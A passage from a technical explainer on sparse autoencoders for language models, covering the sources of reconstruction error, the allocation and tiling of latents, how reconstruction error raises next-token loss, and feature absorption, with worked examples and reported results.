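| 16,384 | 240 | 32% |

Each active latent can account for only a small part of a vector that is spread over thousands of dimensions. A wider dictionary offers slightly better matches, but activating four times as many latents reduces the error more than making the dictionary 64 times wider.

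### Splitting the error into two parts

Engels and colleagues studied the error directly. They took open autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and calculated the error vector $e = x - \hat{x}$ for about 247,000 tokens. They then fitted a linear map from the activation to the error:

$$e(x) = Bx + c + r(x)$$

The linear part, $Bx + c$, is the best linear prediction, and the nonlinear part, $r(x)$, is what remains. The linear map was fitted on 150,000 tokens and tested on the others.

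A missing feature tends to produce linear error. Suppose an activation is $(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the values of two features, and the autoencoder has a latent only for the first. The error is $(0, b)$, which a linear map can predict exactly from the activation by copying its second coordinate.

A feature that has a latent can still produce nonlinear error. If the latent fires only when the feature's value exceeds 0.5, a value of 0.3 leaves an error of 0.3 and a value of 1 leaves none. The error rises with the feature's value up to the threshold and then drops to zero, so no linear map can predict it well.

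Engels and colleagues report in their paper's summary that a linear map can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. In the detailed results, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, averaged over its coordinates, across models, layers, widths and sparsity levels. A separate linear prediction of the squared norm explained between 70% and 95% of its variance.

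The error's length can be predicted from the activation, which is further evidence of missing features. If the missing features have perpendicular directions $y_i$ and each has a fixed strength $s_i$ when active, the squared length of the error is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active ones, which equals the dot product of the activation with $\sum_i s_i y_i$. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction would be less accurate.

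Shrinkage explains only part of the linear map's result. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations, but if the map had only corrected for this, its output would have pointed in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5.

### What changes with width and L0

In the middle layers (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B), a wider autoencoder with the same L0 had less linear error but roughly the same nonlinear error. The same pattern appeared on individual tokens. Raising L0, however, reduced the nonlinear error. At four other layers, the nonlinear error also seemed to fall somewhat with width, but there were too few autoencoders at those layers to be sure.

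Wider autoencoders had large errors on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones. Engels and colleagues predicted much of the variation across tokens in a large autoencoder's squared error by multiplying a small autoencoder's squared error on the same tokens by a constant.

To see whether the two parts contained different things, they trained a new autoencoder on each. They used the errors of an autoencoder with 16,000 latents, because its linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. The new autoencoder had a normalised MSE of 0.54 on the linear part and 0.59 on the nonlinear part. The latents trained on the linear part were also easier to interpret, scoring about five percentage points higher on how well a language model could predict their activity from a description. Both differences are modest, but they suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer features left to learn. Both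 parts harm next-token prediction roughly in proportion to their size.

Engels and colleagues explain these results by dividing the error into three sources:

- **Missing features** have no latent yet, so a wider autoencoder can learn them.
- **A dense component** is spread over too many dimensions for a few latents to describe. It could be noise or features that are not linear directions.
- **Introduced error** comes from features that the autoencoder has learned but represents inaccurately, for example by omitting a weak one or misjudging its value.

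In this account, the linear part of the error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, and the nonlinear part is mostly error that the autoencoder itself introduces. The fitted floor is higher than the nonlinear error, so some linear error should also remain in very wide autoencoders. The dense component could account for it.

The researchers tested this interpretation on artificial activations made from an autoencoder's own latents. Their estimate of the dense component rose with the amount of noise added to the activations (a correlation of 0.98), and their estimate of introduced error rose with the amount added to the reconstruction (0.90). But a similar test with random directions instead of learned ones failed, so the method depends on how real latents are arranged.

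### How sparsity can cause the floor

In the middle layers, activating more latents per token clearly reduced nonlinear error, but making the autoencoder wider did not clearly reduce it. Extra width should have helped if the error came mainly from missing features, so this points to the limit on active latents as an important cause of the remaining error. For example, if the model has 100 features active on a token and the autoencoder may use only 60 latents, it has to omit or combine some features even if it has a latent for each one. It can represent more of them separately only if L0, the number of active latents per token, increases.

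This evidence is only suggestive, because a higher L0 should reduce almost any kind of error, including noise. The encoder might also be activating the wrong latents. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the decoder but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that selects latents step by step for each activation. With the same number of active latents, the total error fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. Poor selection of latents therefore does not seem to explain most of the nonlinear error, so the sparsity limit and the decoder directions are likelier causes.

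The decoder directions can be wrong even when an autoencoder has enough latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained only about 67% of the variance, and only three features had a latent pointing close to their direction. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the same setting, so much of the error came from the training method. None of the error came from noise, curved features or a shortage of latents.

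### Features that form circles

Some concepts seem to need several dimensions instead of a single direction. Some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and changing the activation within that plane changes the model's answers about days. Curves and surfaces that represent concepts in this way are called feature manifolds.

Four latents pointing right, left, up and down can reconstruct every point on a circle exactly, but most points need two active latents. For example, the point at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1 needs 0.71 of "right" and 0.71 of "up", so its L1 penalty is $1.41\lambda$. A fifth latent pointing at 45 degrees could represent it alone, with an activation of 1 and a penalty of $\lambda$.

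The sparsity penalty is therefore lower when an autoencoder adds latents that each cover a short arc, which is called tiling. Averaged over the circle, the L1 penalty falls from $1.27\lambda$ with the four latents to almost $\lambda$ with very many. The reduction is small, but each new latent increases it slightly. The extra latents do not represent new concepts, and an autoencoder that can activate two latents at a time doesn't need them for accurate reconstruction.

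### How an autoencoder divides its latents

Michaud and colleagues asked when an autoencoder would spend its latents on tiling common features instead of learning rare ones. Their model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. The total loss is then a sum over features:

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

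Here $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ appears, $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss each time the feature appears. $N$ is the total number of latents ($n$ in earlier formulas). Training amounts to choosing the division of latents that minimizes the sum.

In the simplest case, each feature is either absent or present with value 1. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it appears. With one latent, the autoencoder reconstructs the feature perfectly, and only the sparsity penalty, $\lambda$, remains. A second latent would not help. Giving feature $i$ a latent therefore reduces the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the feature appears, so an autoencoder with $N$ latents does best by giving one to each of the $N$ most common features. If $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the features left out make the error proportional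 to $N^{-\alpha}$, as in the earlier account of scaling. With $\alpha = 0.5$, four times as many latents would halve the error. The error has no floor in this case because every feature eventually gets a latent.

For features that can be tiled, the model assumes that the loss falls as $L_i(n_i) = n_i^{-\beta}$. At the best division, moving one latent from any feature to another would bring no gain, which gives

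$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

The result depends on whether tiling a feature pays off quickly or slowly:

| | Number of features found | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha < \beta$ | Proportional to $N$ | Falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ |
| $\beta < \alpha$ | Proportional to $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ | Falls as $N^{-\beta}$ |

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the first few latents capture most of a feature, and new latents soon reduce error more by representing other features. If $\beta$ is smaller, new latents keep going to common features. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the most common feature would take up about a third of all latents, and an autoencoder with ten times as many latents would represent only five times as many features.

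A single feature can take up most of the latents, as in the simulation where 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues assumed that tiling helps only with the most common feature and that every other feature needs one latent. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ much lower. If $\beta$ is 0.05 and the common feature already has 97 million latents, one more would reduce the loss by about $2\times10^{-10}$ of that feature's original loss. A latent for the three-millionth feature would reduce the loss by about the same amount, because that feature is so rare.

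Neither case produces a true constant, but a very slow power law can look like one. With $\beta = 0.05$, a 64-fold increase in width would reduce the loss by only 19%. Zaher and colleagues compared the formula with a floor against three alternatives, including a sum of two power laws, at six layers of Gemma 2. The formula with a floor fit best at five of the six, after accounting for the number of parameters in each formula. This favours a constant within the range of widths tested, but it doesn't show what would happen in much wider autoencoders.

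### Which case applies to language models

Michaud and colleagues left this question open because they knew neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ for real language models. They trained autoencoders on artificial spheres and measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for spheres with six to eight dimensions. For high-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling until the autoencoder used at least 10,000 latents.

Their estimates of $\alpha$ are much less certain. One comes from how quickly the firing frequencies of Gemma Scope latents fall with rank, which they take to imply an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. The measured frequencies fell with exponents of 0.57 to 0.74, but in the model this exponent is $1+\alpha$, so the measurements would make $\alpha$ negative, which the model does not allow. Another estimate, which they call highly speculative, takes $\alpha$ from language models' own scaling laws and gives 0.07 to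 0.34.

The best evidence against widespread tiling comes from features that vary in strength, which the researchers consider more realistic than features of fixed strength. When they placed points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. The autoencoders used one latent for each positive direction and one for each negative, like the four latents on the circle. This happened with both ReLU and JumpReLU.

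The researchers also looked for tightly packed latents in Gemma Scope. Latents that tile a simple curve should point in almost the same direction as their neighbours, but few latents did. Some autoencoders had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one autoencoder the researchers examined, all these neighbours were dead, so the pairs were not dividing a curve between them. This test could still miss latents spread over a surface with many dimensions, where neighbours can be further apart.

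Other studies have found many latents devoted to a single direction or concept. In one case described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, an ordinary autoencoder assigned 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an autoencoder trained to preserve the model's predictions and later activations assigned two. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counted pairs of latents with cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median autoencoder, the most dominant quarter of latents had 1.64 times as many such pairs per latent as the average. This fits the concern that latents accumulate on a few features, but the imbalance is far smaller than in the simulation.

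Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for tiling in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five kinds of autoencoder with 64, 128 or 256 active latents and found that reconstructing concepts such as colours, temperatures and years took far more latents than the number of dimensions each concept occupied. Among the latents for years, some responded to the final digit and so fired on every tenth year, while others indicated the decade. Real autoencoders therefore do spread curved features over many partly redundant latents. They didn't measure whether the number of latents per concept keeps growing with width, so the results don't settle which case of the allocation model applies.

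Raising L0 may not be a complete solution. Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on sums of artificial circles, spheres and other shapes. A compact group of latents represented each shape best when $k$ was about 4. With a lower $k$, unrelated latents each covered parts of several shapes. With a higher $k$, many redundant latents fired for each point and became less specific.

### Curvature and the size of the floor

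Curvature may also help explain why the floor differs between layers. A few latents can approximate a curved surface as flat near a point, but the surface bends away from that approximation farther out. Zaher and colleagues found that, within each of the two Gemma 2 models, layers with more curved activations and more local dimensions had higher fitted floors. However, they could estimate floors at only three layers per model, and curvature and dimension tended to rise together.

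To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, researchers trained TopK autoencoders with $k$ = 32 and up to 4,096 latents on 150 artificial surfaces with 4 to 16 dimensions. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly error fell with width, while curvature explained 9%. For the error left at the largest width, curvature explained 51% and dimension 23%. The autoencoders reconstructed completely flat surfaces almost perfectly.

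Zaher and colleagues conclude that curvature leaves an error that falls only slowly over the widths researchers can train, and that it is unknown whether this error would persist at greater widths. They also argue that some error would remain even with unlimited latents if $k$ is too small to cover the directions in which the surface bends, which means a $k$ below 135 for a surface with 15 dimensions. This cannot be strictly true, because unlimited latents would include a separate one for each point on the surface. More active latents can follow the bends more closely, which is another reason for the floor to fall as L0 rises.

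## How reconstruction error turns into next-token loss

Even the widest autoencoders leave some reconstruction error, which can harm the language model's predictions. A smaller error generally causes a smaller increase in next-token loss (the delta loss), but two errors of the same size can increase the loss by very different amounts.

### Anthropic's results at three penalties

Besides L0 and squared error, Conerly and colleagues measured the fraction of loss recovered by their April 2024 autoencoders, all with 131,072 latents:

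| Activations | L1 coefficient | L0 | Normalised MSE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 100 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 39 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 10 | 20 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 5 | 70 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 10 | 26 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
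| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 82 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

On the residual stream, raising the coefficient from 2 to 10 cut L0 from 82 to 9. The squared error grew 2.7-fold, but the unrecovered loss grew 3.8-fold, from 4.3% to 16.1%. The error and unrecovered loss grew 2.7-fold and 3.6-fold in the four-layer model's MLP, and 4.3-fold and 5.1-fold in the one-layer model. Squared error alone would therefore understate the damage from making these autoencoders sparser. Some of the extra damage may come from shrinkage, which also increases with the penalty.

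The percentages are harder to compare between the MLP and the residual stream because deleting an MLP's activations removes one component's contribution, while deleting the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far. At similar L0, the residual stream autoencoder recovers 95.7% with 82 latents, and the MLP autoencoder recovers 92.9% with 70. If deleting the MLP's activations raised the loss by 0.5 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) and deleting the residual stream raised it by 7, the unrecovered loss would be 0.04 nats for the MLP and 0.30 for the residual stream. The residual stream autoencoder would then raise the loss about eight times as much as the MLP autoencoder, despite its higher percentage.

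### Why a high percentage can hide serious damage

The 16-million-latent autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The two figures are compatible because deleting the residual stream raises the loss so much. If the increase were 10 nats, for example, the remaining 1.8% would be 0.18 nats. Language models improve slowly with compute, so a developer might need ten times as much compute to lower the loss by 0.18 nats.

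Gao and colleagues consider the compute comparison more natural because it relates the increase in loss to the compute developers use to improve predictions. But it requires knowing how loss depends on compute for models like the one under study. OpenAI had that information for GPT-4, but outside researchers rarely have it for the models they study. They can still report delta loss in nats, which doesn't depend on a deletion baseline.

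Delta loss can also miss changes in the model's predictions, because it considers only the probability of the token that really came next. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reconstruction changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the delta loss is zero. Researchers therefore often measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as well:

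$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities before and after the replacement, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The KL divergence is zero only if all the probabilities stay the same. In the example it is 0.42 nats.

### When squared error predicts the loss

Gao and colleagues found a clean relationship between squared error and damage when they held L0 fixed and varied only the autoencoder's width. Both delta loss and KL divergence followed a power law in the MSE:

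$$\Delta \approx c\cdot \mathrm{MSE}^{\,b}$$

A researcher who compares widths at one sparsity level can therefore use squared error as a reasonable guide to delta loss. The constants $c$ and $b$ have to come from measurements and may not carry over to another L0 or training method.

The relationship between reconstruction error and next-token loss did not hold when Gao and colleagues raised $k$ after training, because squared error worsened more than the loss did. The extra latents probably add false components to the reconstruction, and the model seems to tolerate these better than the errors in an ordinary reconstruction.

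The training method also affects how much a given reconstruction error raises next-token loss. At an L0 of 128 and equal MSE, TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small gave a lower delta loss than autoencoders with other activation functions. Gao and colleagues found the same on GPT-4, although they were less confident in those runs. Autoencoders can therefore rank differently by squared error than by loss, as BatchTopK and JumpReLU did on Gemma 2 2B.

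### Why equal errors can do unequal damage

A short expansion shows why the size of an error doesn't determine its effect. Let $\ell(x)$ be the next-token loss on one token as a function of the activation $x$, and let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error. For a small error,

$$\ell(\hat{x}) \approx \ell(x) - g\cdot e + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{\top} H e$$

The vector $g$ is the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss in each direction. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes.

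The curvature term can differ greatly between errors of the same length. Take the activation (2, 0.3) from the colour example and two reconstructions, (2, 0) and (1.7, 0.3). Both have a squared error of 0.09. Suppose the gradient is zero and the loss has a curvature of 0.1 along the horizontal axis and 4 along the vertical axis. The first reconstruction has a vertical error, which raises the loss by ½ × 4 × 0.09 = 0.18. The second has a horizontal error, which raises the loss by ½ × 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.0045, one fortieth as much.

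The gradient term can be positive or negative, so an error can lower the loss on a particular token. Random errors that are equally likely to point either way cancel in this term on average, but an autoencoder's errors depend on the activation, so they may not cancel. Replacing activations with reconstructions can lower the average loss only if the model's own predictions are imperfect. If its probabilities were exactly right, the average delta loss would equal the average KL divergence, which is never negative.

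Delta loss would be proportional to squared error if only the curvature term mattered and errors always pointed in the same mix of directions. In Anthropic's table, delta loss grew faster than squared error as L0 fell. The errors of the sparser autoencoders may have pointed in more harmful directions, or they may have been too large for a two-term expansion to be accurate.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested how damage to a model's output grows with the size of a change to its activations. They rotated real activations near the beginning of GPT-2 small in random directions, and the output hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from random vectors instead, the output began to change immediately.

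Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that the model corrects errors. Interference constantly produces small false signals, so a model should benefit from ignoring small changes in its activations. If so, it could also ignore a small reconstruction error but not a large one. Their experiments were early and used ten-token sequences, and they warn that there may be simpler explanations, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on unrealistic activations.

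### Are autoencoder errors unusually harmful?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared reconstructions with random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than the random vectors, as Lee and Heimersheim recount in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). Gurnee called the errors pathological. The result worried researchers because it suggested that autoencoders were systematically losing information the model needed, even when their squared error was low.

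Researchers then disagreed about what "random" should mean. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If most of the variation lay along 50 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, for example, a random error would have only about 7% of its squared length there. The rest would lie in directions that the model may hardly use. An autoencoder's error is the part of a real activation that it failed to reconstruct, so more of that error probably lies in directions the model uses.

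Heimersheim and Mendel used a more realistic baseline. They generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moved the original activation towards them. The model was much more sensitive to these changes than to changes in random directions chosen without regard to the covariance.

Lee and Heimersheim later found a flaw in this baseline. Moving from $x$ towards another activation $y$ adds a multiple of $y - x$, which subtracts part of $x$. This subtraction does extra damage, and an autoencoder's error doesn't necessarily include one. They replaced the baseline with the difference between two other activations, $y_1 - y_2$, which were either real or random with matching covariance.

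Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's comparison on about 2 million tokens. The original result held against random errors in all directions, but most of the gap disappeared against the new baselines. At layer 6, autoencoders with various L0s had nearly the same KL divergence as the baseline with matching covariance. Results varied considerably at other layers, and they did not explain why.

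The errors therefore seem to be about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size, at least in GPT-2 small. This makes them less mysterious, but they still increase next-token loss by the same amount. It also means that adding uniform random noise to activations is a poor way to estimate how much loss an autoencoder's error will add.

Lee and Heimersheim also found that sparsity affects the direction of the error. When they scaled the errors of ordinary autoencoders to the same length, those from autoencoders with a lower L0 changed the model's output more. Sparser autoencoders therefore have larger errors that also affect the output more for their size. This could help explain why the unrecovered loss rose faster than squared error in Anthropic's table, although the models and autoencoders were different.

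When Lee and Heimersheim added the decoder direction of an inactive latent to the activation, latents from sparser autoencoders affected the output more. All the latents they tested had a larger effect than uniform random directions, but only some exceeded the realistic baseline. A low L0 may therefore give latents more influence on the output but make the reconstruction less faithful.

### Which part of the error does the damage

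Engels and colleagues tested whether the linear or the nonlinear part of the error causes most of the drop in performance, using autoencoders on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They added each part back to the reconstruction in turn, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much of the lost performance returned.

Adding back each part of the error reduced the loss roughly as much as expected from its size, with the linear part perhaps helping slightly more. The nonlinear part therefore also makes predictions worse. Widening the autoencoder hardly reduces this part in the middle layers, so some of the damage to predictions should remain there.

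Two reconstructions with the same squared error and the same L0 can also preserve different information. Deshpande (2026) proved this in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* for linear readouts, which predict some property of the text from the activation using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Each reconstruction can preserve a readout that the other distorts.

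Two autoencoders with the same squared error and sparsity can affect a readout differently. Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One autoencoder reconstructs the first as (1.5, 0), and another reconstructs the second as (0, 1.5). Neither makes any other error, so both have a total squared error of 0.25, and both use one active latent per activation. Suppose also that a readout is fitted with a penalty of 0.5 to output 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second. Fitted on the original data, it outputs 0.50 for the first activation. When it is refitted on the reconstructions, it outputs 0.69 with the first autoencoder and still 0.50 with the second. For a readout that detects the second activation, the results are reversed.

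Deshpande then trained BatchTopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small at $k$ = 32, with an extra loss term that penalized changes in the readouts' predictions. In three pairs of runs, the extra term reduced the average distortion of readouts by 10.6–11.4% compared with ordinary training, and reconstruction error fell very slightly. Each training step took about 21% more computation. In every group of test activations, ordinary training still preserved some readouts better.

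These results concern readouts that a researcher refits after reconstruction, but the language model's later layers can't adjust in this way. For example, applying the same rotation to every activation would leave the refitted readouts' predictions unchanged but could ruin the model's. In Deshpande's tests, the new autoencoders preserved the model's average predictions about as well as ordinary ones, but did worse on a task where the model must choose the right name to complete a sentence.

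### Newer measurements of sparsity and loss

He et al. compared their Qwen3-1.7B autoencoders, which have 16K or 65K latents, at target L0s of 80 and 160. Averaged over layers, doubling the target had little effect on the variance explained but generally reduced delta loss, so variance explained alone would understate the benefit of the extra active latents.

One possible reason is that a few directions contain most of the variance. Suppose one direction accounts for 90% of it and the autoencoder reconstructs that direction perfectly. If more active latents cut the error on the other directions from 30% to 20% of their variance, the total variance explained would rise only from 97% to 98%. The loss could improve much more if the model depends heavily on those other directions. He and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

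They also found that autoencoders on attention outputs recovered the model's performance less well than those on the residual stream or MLP. Lieberum and colleagues had found that delta loss in Gemma 2 was largest on the residual stream, so the most damaging place to insert a reconstruction apparently depends on the model or the autoencoders.

In diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the missing tokens over several steps, inserting an autoencoder can even improve the loss. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 16K latents on two of these models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. At shallow layers and low L0, replacing activations with reconstructions lowered the cross-entropy on masked tokens. This effect was much weaker or absent in comparable models that generate text from left to right.

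When delta loss is negative, the model's predictions are better on average with the reconstruction than with the original activation. The autoencoder may be removing something from the activation that was hurting them. The predictions have still changed, so a negative delta loss doesn't show that the reconstruction is faithful. For researchers who want to understand the original model, KL divergence is a better measure here because it counts every change in the predictions, including improvements.

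### How later layers amplify an error

An error has to pass through the rest of the model before it affects the output. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measured this in Llama-3-8B by inserting reconstructions at eight layers:

| Layer | KL divergence (bits) | Tokens with the same top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.1 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 7.7 | 14.7% |
| 20 | 3.9 | 36.2% |
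| 30 | 1.1 | 67.0% |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that errors at later layers were less harmful partly because the reconstructions were better there and partly because fewer layers remained to amplify the error. To separate these effects, they followed each error through the next few layers and compared the predictions at each point. Errors at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two layers, while errors at layers 24 to 30 started smaller and grew little over the same distance.

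The values for early layers may exaggerate the problem, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal applied their own TopK rule to pretrained autoencoders, and that rule may differ from the one used in training. With the reconstruction at layer 4, the model's predictions were almost as bad as uniform guessing over all tokens. In GPT-2 small, their results varied much less between layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, He et al. found that recovery was best in the first two layers, fell sharply in the next few, and then gradually improved.

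### Training on the model's predictions

Squared error predicts the increase in next-token loss imperfectly, so researchers have tried to train autoencoders to reduce that increase directly. In Conerly and colleagues' April 2024 update, other Anthropic researchers propose penalising the first-order term of the expansion, $|e\cdot g|$, along with squared error. They also propose a penalty that would make only a few latents responsible for the loss on each token. In a brief test on a one-layer model, the resulting latents looked about as good as ordinary ones, but the researchers did not consider the result conclusive.

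End-to-end training, which Dan Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, is more direct. It inserts the reconstruction into the model, runs the remaining layers, and adjusts the autoencoder to minimise the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones. The autoencoder can then ignore directions that don't affect the output. Lee and Heimersheim note that these autoencoders preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0, although their squared error is generally high.

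If training doesn't penalize squared error, the reconstruction might produce the right prediction through a different computation from the one the model normally uses. Braun and colleagues therefore prefer a variant that also keeps the activations in later layers close to their original values.

End-to-end training doesn't necessarily find directions with a stronger influence on the output. At an L0 of about 30 in GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim found that latents from purely end-to-end training had the weakest effects. At small perturbation sizes, latents from ordinary training had stronger effects than those from the variant. They suspect that end-to-end latents are spread more evenly over all directions, including ones the model hardly uses. They also caution that comparing the methods at equal L0 may be unfair, since an end-to-end autoencoder preserves more of the model's performance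 with the same number of active latents.

End-to-end training also takes more compute than ordinary training because it has to run the later layers and pass gradients back through them at every step, whereas ordinary training can use stored activations.

### Adapting the language model to the autoencoder

It is also possible to leave the autoencoder alone and change the language model. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way of fine-tuning. LoRA keeps each weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

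$$W' = W + AB$$

For a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix, a rank-64 addition requires training 256,000 numbers instead of 4 million. Chen and colleagues trained these additions to minimise the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the autoencoder inserted.

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on the Gemma Scope autoencoders. Training on 15 million tokens removed 30–55% of the delta loss at every sparsity level, width, layer and model size they tried, leaving between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. The improvement was largest for autoencoders with a low L0, probably because they had more loss to recover. For JumpReLU autoencoders, they adapted only the layers after the autoencoder, since changing earlier layers would change its input and could alter its L0.

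They also trained TopK and end-to-end autoencoders with 64 active latents, and recorded how long each method took to reach a given loss:

| Model | Next-token loss | TopK with adapted model | End-to-end | TopK alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 hours | 37 hours | 59 hours |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 hours | 243 hours | Not reached |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 hours | 96 hours | Not reached |
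| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 hours | 156 hours | Not reached |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.67 | Not reached | 213 hours | Not reached |

Adaptation was faster in every case where it hit the target, but end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss on the Llama model. Adaptation also has a disadvantage for interpretability, because the latents now belong to a slightly different model. The adapted layers may use the activation differently from the original ones even when the predictions are similar, so a researcher who wants to explain the original model needs to check conclusions on that model too.

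Next-token loss rises much further when researchers insert several autoencoders at once, as they might to trace how latents in one layer affect latents in another. With five autoencoders in Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues measured a loss of almost 10 nats, worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency alone. Adapting the model reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats with seven autoencoders, and from 3.55 to 2.45 with three. The adapted model with three autoencoders predicted text better than the original model did with one.

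## How sparsity pressure distorts general and specific concepts

Sparsity can change what a latent means even when it causes no reconstruction error. This happens most clearly when a specific concept always implies a general one, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". The autoencoder can then use one fewer active latent by representing both concepts with the specific latent, so the general latent does not activate on that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*.

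### A worked example

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and "short" as (0, 1). The activation is (1, 1) on the word "short" and (1, 0) on any other word that starts with S. An autoencoder with a separate latent for each concept activates both latents on "short".

However, the "short" latent could reconstruct the activation by itself if its decoder direction were (1, 1), the sum of the two concept directions. The "starts with S" latent would keep its decoder direction of (1, 0), but its encoder direction would become (1, −1). The dot product of that encoder direction with the activation is 1 on other S words and 0 on "short".

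| Word | Activation | Separate latents ("starts with S", "short") | With absorption ("starts with S", "short") |
|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Another S word | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Both autoencoders reconstruct every activation perfectly. If "short" makes up one token in 5,000, absorption lowers the average L0 by 0.0002. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, the loss falls by $0.0002\lambda$, so absorption gives the lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is positive.

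Absorption reduces L0 only slightly for any one word, but the reductions add up over the vocabulary. If every word had its own latent and that latent absorbed the word's first letter, L0 would fall by one on every word. At an L0 of 20, this would free 5% of the active latents. Most words also imply other general concepts, and absorbing each of them removes another active latent. For example, Chanin and colleagues cite earlier work that decomposed an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

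The L1 penalty rewards absorption even when it is incomplete. Chanin and colleagues proved this for an autoencoder whose specific latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the general direction. The reconstruction stays perfect for any $\delta$ from 0 to 1, while the average sum of the two latent values is

$$p_{\text{both}}(2-\delta) + p_{\text{general}}$$

where $p_{\text{both}}$ is how often the two concepts occur together and $p_{\text{general}}$ is how often the general one occurs alone. The sum falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. Their proof lets decoder directions grow longer, which can lower an L1 penalty by itself. But the incentive remains if every direction has length one, because full absorption still lowers the sum on "short" from 2 to 1.41.

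### Absorption in toy models

Chanin and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial activations with four perpendicular features, using an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty. One feature was active 25% of the time and the others 5%. When all four were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the rarer features appear only together with the common one, without changing how often it appeared. The rarer feature's latent absorbed the common feature's direction, and the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever both were present. The two features that remained independent were unaffected.

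Absorption was only partial when the general feature varied in strength. The specific latent adds both concepts in a fixed ratio, so it can't match every combination of strengths. In this experiment, it supplied about 0.78 of the general feature, and the general latent supplied any remainder. The general latent had a value of 0.22 when the feature's true strength was 1, 0.12 when it was 0.9, and zero when it was 0.75. A general latent can therefore fire on the right input but greatly understate the concept's strength.

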